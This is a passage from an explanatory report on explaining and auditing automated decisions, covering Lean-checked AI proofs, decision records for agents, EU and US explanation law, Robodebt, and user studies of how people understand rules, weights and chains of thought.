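The first is what the lender meant. Under the second, an applicant needs a stable income even with a guarantor, so two of the eight kinds of applicant get the wrong answer. For both, the solver would produce a valid proof that the lender should refuse the loan.

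An auditor who can read the formula would find this mistake faster than one in a network's weights. The lender could also have the model translate the policy once, have a person check the translation, and use it for every applicant. But the model would still have to translate each applicant's documents into facts, and a sentence such as "my sister will act as guarantor if the bank requires it" doesn't translate neatly into true or false. The trace shows which facts the solver received, but not why the model wrote them that way.

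### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians now face the same division on a much larger scale. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written as computer code. It is the most widely adopted one, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Every step must pass a check by a small central program, the kernel. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) adds that people can export a proof and check it independently, so they needn't rely on a single program.

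In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody has to read both the code and the paper to check that their statements match.

The post illustrates this with two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as coded is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that made a theorem easier than intended would be more troublesome, because the easier theorem might have a valid proof.

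For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from later in the paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised papers, carries a similar warning. The kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the statements match the originals.

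Just reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and understanding that statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof had succeeded.

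In the terms used for expert systems, a checked proof is a justification. It gives conclusive grounds for the theorem, which MYCIN's trace never gave for its medical rules. It is not a trace of how the model found the proof, because the code omits the abandoned attempts and does not show why the model tried one lemma before another. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not need that history, but someone deciding how far to trust the same model on a problem without a checker would want it.

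A proof can be conclusive without being readable. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second would take about five months without a break. Xena's author tried to check it on an ordinary machine, which ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

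## Reconstructing a decision for an auditor or a court

An auditor reviewing a loan refusal eight months later has to establish what the lender decided, from which data, with which version of the program and on what grounds. The lender may have changed the data and software since then, so whether the auditor can do this depends on the lender's records as well as the type of model. A Lean proof, by contrast, contains every step needed to check it, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can do so years later.

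*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a decision can be reproduced from evidence that explains it. If an auditor re-runs a recorded decision and gets the same result, the record is accurate, but the auditor may still not know why the system decided as it did.

### What a decision record contains

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, proposes six groups of fields for each automated decision:

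- **Context:** the data the system had, and where they came from.
- **Logic:** the rules or model that processed the data, with the version.
- **Boundary:** the threshold or condition that separates one outcome from another.
- **Quality:** signs of how reliable the output was, such as a confidence score.
- **Override:** whether a person or a higher authority intervened, and why.
- **Time:** when each step happened, with sequence numbers and a chain of cryptographic fingerprints that would reveal later tampering.

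Solozobov gives the example of a bank whose model scores each payment for fraud risk. One payment scores 0.72 and goes through, because the bank reviews only payments that score 0.75 or more. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs to know the score, the model's version, the threshold and the bank's reason for choosing it. A log entry of "checked, approved" would prove that the bank followed its procedure, but would not help anyone find out whether the score or the threshold was at fault.

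Solozobov then rates four types of system by which fields they fill automatically, without extra logging or explanation tools:

| Field | Rule engine | Trained model plus rules | Trained classifier with human review | Team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Logic | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Boundary | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Quality | yes | partly | partly | no |
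| Override | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Time | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| **Filled** | **5 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **1 of 6** | **0 of 6** |

A rule engine is well suited to reconstructing a decision because its rules are the decision logic and include the thresholds. It falls short only in proving what happened at the time of the decision, since rules don't produce tamper-proof logs by themselves.

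The trained classifier receives the top score for logic because its owner can store the weights and rerun the model on the same input. An auditor could reproduce a refusal exactly without learning what in the application caused it. The auditor has only approximations of the decision boundary, such as SHAP scores, which can change when the developer retrains the model. The record can show that a human reviewer approved the refusal, but not whether the reviewer thought about it first.

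An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and websites. In the systems Solozobov considers, one agent divides a task among others, which may divide it again. Each agent keeps its own log, and the decision is spread across many steps. The models' output is also partly random, so a second run may go differently. The logs would show that an agent had sent a payment, but often not why it had the authority to send it. If one of the agents runs on another company's model, the organisation using the agents can't force that company to record more. Simpler agents with a fixed set of steps would score better.

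Solozobov designed the six fields and assigned all 24 ratings by analysing how each type of system works, without measuring records from real systems. Counting only what a system records automatically also favours rule engines. With half marks for "partly", the classifier's score rises from 0.17 to 0.58 and the agents' from 0 to 0.17, though the ranking stays the same. A bank with a trained classifier and careful logging could keep better records than one with a rule engine and no archive of its old rules.

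Even a complete record contains only what the system received, which may be wrong. In another of Solozobov's examples, out-of-date information lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 0.85 to 0.62, so nobody reviews the payment. Its record looks the same as an honest payment's. Rule engines have this problem too. MYCIN, for example, had to rely on the doctor's reading of a laboratory report.

### Finding failures in agents' logs

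Agents need more careful logging than a program that makes one decision at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording each decision's inputs, the action chosen, any alternatives the system considered and the version of the rule or model that made the choice. Each step should also have an identifier linking it to the step that led to it. The log should not include every word the model produces, because the decisions would be hard to find among thousands of entries. It should also distinguish information that someone deliberately withheld from information the system never captured.

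Better logs seem to help people find where an agent went wrong. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which methods for locating failures improved by up to 76.5% when given the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared execution logs with feature attribution. They recorded one agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and another on 33 web-search tasks. GPT-5, a language model, read each log without seeing the outcome and checked it for six kinds of fault. On the airline tasks, the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it.

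To test attribution, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, one for each kind of fault. They trained a simple model to predict success from these marks and calculated SHAP scores for it. The scores ranked the faults by how much they mattered overall in predicting success, but could not show what had gone wrong in a particular run. This was almost inevitable, because the marks contain no information about individual steps. The study is therefore better evidence that logs are useful than that they would outperform attribution in a fair comparison.

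The results also depend on GPT-5's judgement, and *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites research in which leading language models were unreliable at diagnosing failures from logs. The published percentages correspond to 19 failed airline runs and 31 successful ones, but the paper gives totals of 22 and 28. A fault that is common in failed runs also may not have caused the failures. A person who suspects a particular step can at least look it up in the log, which they can't do with a SHAP score.

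### The EU court ruling on credit scores

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. But the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

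In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation requires a credit agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the system is no excuse. The explanation is meant to let people challenge decisions that a computer has made alone. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

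A long rule trace could therefore fail this test while a counterfactual passes it, even if the decision came from a deep network. Suppose the toy lender refuses someone with a stable income, a past default and no guarantor. It could tell them that they would have got the loan with a guarantor, or without the default. The lender can find this out just by running the same version of its program on the altered data. SHAP scores would be a poor substitute, because they don't reliably show how changing the data would affect the result. Surrogates and language models' written reasoning are also risky, because they may describe a procedure that the lender did not apply.

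A short explanation is difficult to verify, which was part of the Austrian customer's complaint. An expert advising the Austrian court thought she needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation. The Court of Justice did not give her an automatic right to all this. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A full rule trace or decision record would be more useful to that regulator or court than to the customer.

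### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to keep logs and a separate right to an explanation. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring systems, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The EU has postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Rule traces and agents' execution logs could supply much of this record, but feature attributions could not, because they are calculations about the model rather than records of events.

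Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions in which a person has the final say, so explaining the model alone won't be enough. A school that rejects an applicant partly because of an AI score, for instance, would also have to explain how its staff used the score. A rule trace or a counterfactual could help explain the score, but the school would need a record of the human decision to explain how staff used it.

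The postponement doesn't appear to cover Article 86. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), reports that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged, and the list of amendments in *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not include Article 86. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much people can use Article 86 before then.

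Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation of the assessment's logic and effects. It also argues that people need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. If a lender reports that an applicant's age contributed 40% to a refusal, the applicant learns what influenced the model, but not whether the law allowed the lender to consider age. A rule trace that listed an age limit would have the same gap unless it also cited the legal basis for the limit.

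### US reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, states in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that these reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. It isn't enough to tell applicants that their score was too low, or to tick the closest reason on a standard form. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

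Under the circular, lenders also could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give accurate reasons. Lenders that relied on post-hoc explanations had to be able to check that those explanations were accurate. The regulator withdrew Circular 2022-03 in May 2025, but this did not repeal the law or the rule behind it.

A rule trace fits these requirements well. For the refused loan applicant, it would show that one rule failed because of the past default and the other because there was no guarantor. A feature attribution might also be acceptable, since the lender only has to name the factors, but the lender would need evidence that the factors with the worst scores were the principal reasons. A single counterfactual is less suitable here than under the EU ruling, because an applicant who learned only that a guarantor would have secured the loan would not know that the default had also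 counted against them.

### Robodebt

A decision can be easy to reconstruct and still be unlawful. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. According to Austaxpolicy, for many people the scheme averaged their annual income across the year, compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits, and treated the difference as grounds for a debt.

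Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Their total for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The calculation would show income of $1,000 in every fortnight for which they had reported none, so they would appear to owe money.

A rule engine could record the annual income, the division by 26 and the comparison, and an auditor could repeat every step. But the law required the government to establish what the person had earned in the particular fortnight, and a lawyer quoted by LSJ points out that an annual average can't show this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

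Recipients did not get even this simple explanation. Witnesses told a Senate committee that the debt letters were unclear and did not explain how or why the debt had arisen, according to an extract from its report on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022). When people contacted Centrelink, the government's benefits office, staff could not explain the debts either. The scheme in effect left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

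The government admitted the scheme was unlawful after a recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a test case in 2019. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), by the financial regulator APRA, records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Australia's Prime Minister later put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

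A rule trace would have helped these people if the letters had included it. Anyone who read "assumed income for this fortnight: $1,000" could have used a payslip or bank statement to show that the assumption was false. The trace would not have shown that the method itself was unlawful, because that required comparing the rule with the Social Security Act, which was not part of the calculation.

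## Whether people understand rule explanations better

A Robodebt letter that set out the calculation would have helped only the recipients who could follow it. Only experiments can show whether people understand rules better than scores or saliency maps, though rules may look easier to follow. The results depend a good deal on how the experimenters define understanding.

### Measuring understanding

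Researchers can use four methods to measure what people learn from an explanation of the toy lender's decisions. In forward simulation, each participant predicts the lender's answer for a new applicant, say one with a stable income, a past default and no guarantor. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant must change a fact to reverse the answer, for instance by adding a guarantor. Participants can also answer comprehension questions about the explanation itself, such as whether a guarantor is enough without a stable income. In self-report, they rate how well they think they understood.

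Someone can do well on all of these without knowing whether the lender is right. For example, a participant might predict every refusal but not know which applicants would have repaid. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) separates understanding the model from understanding the task and the model's errors. Chen argues that an explanation alone can teach people about the model, but that they need their own intuitions to learn from it about the task or the model's errors.

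Self-report is easy to collect but can differ widely from the other measures. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer commonsense questions about imaginary characters, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was sometimes wrong. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, or none, and then rated how explainable the agent was on a 30-item questionnaire scored from 30 to 210. The average score was 158 with no explanation, 164 with decision trees, 167 with feature importance and 177 with counterfactuals. Only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was significant.

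Participants' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly (0.15) with the number of questions they answered correctly, and no type of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The weak correlation is not surprising, because accuracy also depends on what people already know. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the "decision tree" was a drawing with three true-or-false checks and no model behind it. The study therefore compared explanation formats, and trees showed no clear advantage.

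### Rules and weights for wine and mushrooms

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared rules with weights using real models. They trained one small network to judge the quality of wine from six measurements and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They then fitted a decision tree and a weighted sum to each network as surrogates. Of the 340 participants, some saw the tree, some saw the weights, and the rest saw one or the other at random on each trial.

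In an earlier study, 24 students thought aloud while using these explanations. One student reading the wine tree noted that the alcohol was 13, above the threshold of 11, that the "vinegar taint" was below 0.56, and that the sulphates were above 0.5, so the answer was "Type 2". The researchers had replaced the real labels so that nobody could rely on what they knew about wine. Students with the weights could multiply each measurement by its weight, add up the results and check whether the total was positive. Some did this roughly, while others ignored the numbers and remembered which way each measurement pushed the answer.

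In the main study, each participant made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to reverse the network's answer by changing one measurement, making more than 27,000 trials in all. The explanation was on the screen in some trials, and participants had to remember it in the others. Rules and weights differed significantly in three comparisons:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the answer for wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
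| Predicting the answer for mushrooms, with the explanation on screen | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Reversing the answer for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The wine data suit a weighted sum because they are closer to linear, meaning that each measurement pushes the answer steadily in one direction. The mushroom data are less linear and suit a tree better, but the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may explain part of its advantage. Participants made better predictions about wine with the weights than with the tree only when they had to remember the explanation. When the explanations were on screen, the researchers reported no significant difference between the two.

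Being able to see the explanation mattered much more for rules than for weights. With the tree in view, people predicted the network's answer correctly 74.8% of the time for wine and 78.7% for mushrooms. Without it, they scored 63.9% on both. People who had learned the weights did about as well with or without them. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall the measurement and threshold at each branch and where the branch leads. One student in the earlier study compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. With weights, it can be enough to remember that alcohol counts in favour.

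Reversing an answer was harder than predicting one, whichever explanation people had. The percentages are not directly comparable, because someone who guesses will predict half the answers correctly but may rarely find a change that reverses one. Still, reversing an answer requires people to reason backward from the answer they want.

The surrogates probably made it harder to reverse the network's answers. The tree and the weights only approximated the network, though the researchers chose cases so that each surrogate agreed with it 90% of the time. A person who applied a surrogate perfectly would therefore have scored 90% on the predictions, but could still have failed to reverse an answer. Suppose the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11, but the network's answer changes only at 11.4. Someone who raises the alcohol from 10.8 to 11.1 has read the tree correctly, but the network's answer stays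 the same. People with the tree tended to make cautious changes like this, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues concluded that the wine tree misrepresented the network's threshold. The score of 26.8% therefore partly reflects differences between the tree and the network, although the study was designed to compare formats.

The explanations were also short, since no path in any tree had more than three questions. Another 300 people failed the screening questions and took no part, so the results cover only people who could already read the displays.

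### Conflicting results from earlier comparisons

Earlier studies also disagreed on whether rules or weights are better. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one in which rules called anchors made people's predictions more precise and took less effort. A broader study found that LIME's weights were better than rules at helping people predict a model's answers. In counterfactual simulation, it found no clear advantage for either, while another study, in which people edited text, favoured weights.

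Some of this conflict may come from how the explanations work. An anchor covers only some cases, so a cautious reader can decline to predict the rest. The predictions they make will then be more precise. LIME's weights suggest an answer for any similar case, which helps a reader who has to predict every case.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, tested explanations of a tool that estimates cancer risk. People's self-reported comprehension often depended more on whether they saw text or a chart than on which method produced the explanation. A study that compares rules in words with scores in a bar chart may therefore be measuring a preference for words.

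### Reading too much into an easy explanation

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who think it covers more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each explanation described a model that predicted the risk of disease, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Both models were simple enough to explain exactly, so the researchers could rule out unfaithful explanations as the cause of any misreading.

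Each participant saw four displays: the model itself, a chart of how important each measurement was, a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements, and a counterfactual. For each display, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The display gave enough information to decide only one of the two.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Guessing would have given about 33%. Participants did no better when the model was a tree than when it was an equation. The tree was the most complete explanation, but they understood it less well than the importance chart, which left out most of the model.

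Participants did much worse on statements that the explanation didn't give them enough information to judge. One statement was that, according to the model, raising a person's insulin and body mass index would raise their predicted risk. The importance chart showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer". Participants made the fewest of these errors with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they lacked the information to answer. With the importance chart and with the model itself, participants who got these statements wrong were significantly more confident than those who got them right.

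Readers of a rule trace can make the same mistake. For example, the first loan applicant might conclude that a stable income was necessary for approval. A comprehension test would not reveal this error if it covered only which rule had fired.

People can also underrate their own understanding. Xuan and colleagues cite a study of a university admissions algorithm in which showing people its inner workings improved their test results but not how well they felt they understood it. They also cite a comparison of symbolic formats, which found decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid, easier to use than trees or written rules. All three can express the same logic, so layout alone can make rules easier or harder to understand.

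### How well people read a language model's reasoning

Training rewards a reasoning model mainly for getting answers right, and *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the resulting chain of thought is not written with readers in mind. People may therefore not find it easier to understand than a tree or a table of weights, even though it is in ordinary English.

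In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people to rate four kinds of reasoning about questions such as which events happened at the same time: DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that a program built by extracting the relevant facts. Twenty-five people rated each kind from 1 to 5. On whether they could follow each step without confusion, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 3.46, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. People also found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more mentally demanding, rating it 4.65 against 2.31 for the program's traces.

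Training other models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning usually improved their accuracy more than training them on the clearer traces, so text that is useful for training a model can be hard for people to follow. The ratings are only self-reports. Readers rated faithfulness by whether the reasoning had gaps and matched the facts provided, which they could judge without knowing how the model reached its answer.

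Interviews suggest why such text is tiring. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants complained that chains of thought were long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of which premise supported which conclusion when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to divide the reasoning into labelled phases with summaries, and displayed these as diagrams. In a study of 18 people, participants described the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort from the diagrams than from the raw text. This is evidence that they understood the text better, but it does not show that the text matched the model's computation, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that it did.

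Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether readers could tell how the steps in a model's reasoning depended on each other. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on.

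For example, a problem said that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model's reasoning included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that led to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model went on to something else. A reader asked to pick the earlier sentence would naturally choose the one that gave the length of a sprint.

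Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. Of the models, they did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%).

These results show that people are bad at guessing how a model's text would have continued, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge what determined the answer. These school problems were easy for the models, so the model whose remark about working step by step was removed may well have calculated the same distance anyway. Still, a reader of MYCIN's history tree wouldn't have to guess at such links, because the tree records which rule needed each fact.

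### Experiments with real inference traces

Most of these studies used surrogates, very small models, or explanations that researchers had written. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* is unusual in testing the output of a working logic system. Participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti from explanations that the researchers generated with xclingo and put into words. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without any.

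Some participants saw the full justification, and others saw a simplified one. One type of simplification removed conditions that were the same for every example, such as spiky leaves when all the flowers had them. This made people faster. The other merged conditions with the same effect, so that "grows in water" became "grows in water or mud". This made people more accurate, perhaps because the full justification for a flower growing in water mentions only water, so readers might not realise that mud has the same effect.

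The full trace was therefore not the easiest version to learn from, even though it had only about six conditions. But because the shortened rule leaves out some conditions, people who had learned it would misclassify a flower with smooth leaves if one turned up later.

An earlier experiment came closer to comparing rules with networks. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression or a tiny neural network by hand, then say how the model's output would change if one input changed slightly. All three models were perfectly accurate on the artificial test data. People did better with trees and logistic regressions than with networks, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. In one example, following five questions in a tree took 17 operations,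 and ten took 32. People could not reliably work through the largest networks in the study, though even these were tiny.

Participants in this study followed a model's real computation, so faithfulness was not in doubt. But the inputs had names like "a" and "b", so the study tested careful tracking of steps more than understanding of a medical or lending decision. The results also support Lipton's point that a large tree could be harder to follow than a small network. Length does not always cause mistakes, though. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments with 900 people in total, in which more complex decision sets slowed people down but did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

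Nobody would work through a modern network by hand, so the practical comparison is between a symbolic trace and a post-hoc explanation of the network. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) compared two post-hoc explanations in a game. When players tried an impossible action, one group saw a saliency map highlighting part of the picture, and the other saw the unmet condition expressed as a named concept. Across 48 usable responses, people who saw the named conditions finished the game in less time and fewer steps on average than those who saw the saliency maps. But the conditions came from a separate explanation procedure rather than from a rule-based program's own trace.

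None of these experiments compares a long trace from a working rule-based system with an explanation of a deep network that does the same job equally well. Such a test would also need participants who know the subject, since a doctor may read a trace of 30 medical rules more easily than a layperson reads six conditions about cacti.

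## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

A doctor who understands every step of a 30-rule trace must still decide whether to act on its conclusion. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people make such decisions, using advice on audits, loans, diagnoses and used-car prices. The results depend a good deal on which outcome the researchers measured.

### Acceptance, reliance and accuracy

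*Acceptance* is how often people follow an AI's advice, or how willing they say they are to follow it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *Accuracy* is the share of people's final decisions that are right.

An explanation can raise acceptance and lower accuracy. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of an AI whose advice is right in 60 of them. The numbers below are invented:

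| | Advice alone | Advice with a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (out of 60) | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 40) | 16 | 28 |
| **Advice accepted (out of 100)** | **64** | **82** |
| **Right decisions (out of 100)** | **72** | **66** |

The officer makes a right decision by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. If *p* is the share of advice that is correct, *a* the share of correct advice the officer follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice the officer follows, then

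accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

An explanation can also raise accuracy without making the officer better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If it makes the officer 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, accuracy changes by 10 × (2*p* − 1) points, where *p* is the proportion of cases the AI gets right. The officer's accuracy rises by 5 points if the AI is right 75% of the time and falls by 2 points if it is right 40% of the time.

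To find out how an explanation affects decisions, researchers have to record people's responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but their methods varied. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

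### Persuading auditors, students and clinicians

Early research on expert systems mostly measured whether users accepted the advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that provided traces of its reasoning, justifications for its conclusions, and descriptions of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors. Justifications, which Clancey had found missing from MYCIN, changed their views most.

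Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions are important and hard to verify. In such fields it is also hard to know whether people were right to change their minds. The experiment therefore shows that justifications persuaded auditors, but not that the auditors made better decisions.

Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, reached a similar conclusion from a study in which 260 students matched products to manufacturing processes. Traces helped people duplicate the system's reasoning, while justifications helped them ratify its conclusions. Justifications also affected how easy people found the system to use, and Everett suggested that acceptance of an expert system might depend on them.

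Everett also found that having to press a single key could affect whether people looked at an explanation. In 1999, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and concluded that people won't use explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommended making explanations specific to the case and displaying them automatically where this was unobtrusive. People wanted explanations mainly when something looked wrong, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked a particular piece of knowledge. This older research was fairly optimistic, because well-designed explanations had improved both performance and learning.

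Gregor and Benbasat used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to explain why justifications persuade. In this model, a claim rests on data, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. When a lender refuses a loan, the claim is that it should refuse, the data might be a past default, the warrant is the lending rule, and the backing might be evidence that people who default once often default again. A rule trace normally supplies the data and the warrant, and a justification adds the backing.

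The backing makes the refusal more convincing, but it doesn't help the officer notice that the default belongs to another customer with the same name. The officer has to see the fact the program used and compare it with the file to notice that. Replacing the trace with a justification could increase acceptance while making such mistakes harder to find.

Recent trials have also found that explanations persuade clinicians to follow advice. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found that advice influenced healthcare workers more when it came with an explanation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice, and accepted the advice more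 readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or the result alone.

Acceptance also correlated with trust, satisfaction and how usable the clinicians found the system. Like the auditors, they responded to reasons that made sense in their own profession. These findings could help a hospital that wants its staff to use a good system, but the hospital would need a different measure to find out whether staff still catch the system's errors.

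### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured how often people made the right decision. One comparison, with about 4,589 participants, was between decisions made with explained AI advice and decisions made without help. The other, with 7,706 participants, was between decisions made with explained and unexplained AI advice.

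Studies use different tasks, so Haag expressed each result as a *standardised mean difference*. In simplified form, this is

(average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. The results were as follows:

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
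| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

In an experiment on used-car prices, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. With that much variation, an effect of 0.52 standard deviations would be about six percentage points, and an effect of 0.09 about one. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

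The true gain may be smaller than one point, because weaker studies, such as those that gave too little information about how they assigned people to groups, reported larger gains from explanations. Only four studies had a high risk of bias, but without them the effect fell to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer clearly different from zero.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02. The effect of feature attribution was significantly above zero, but the three estimates were too uncertain to show that one type was better than another. Haag suspects that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type.

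Haag's review provides weak evidence about rules and none about rule traces themselves. It grouped anchors, which are a type of rule, with counterfactuals, and most of the studies it covered used post-hoc explanations. It also excluded studies of forward simulation.

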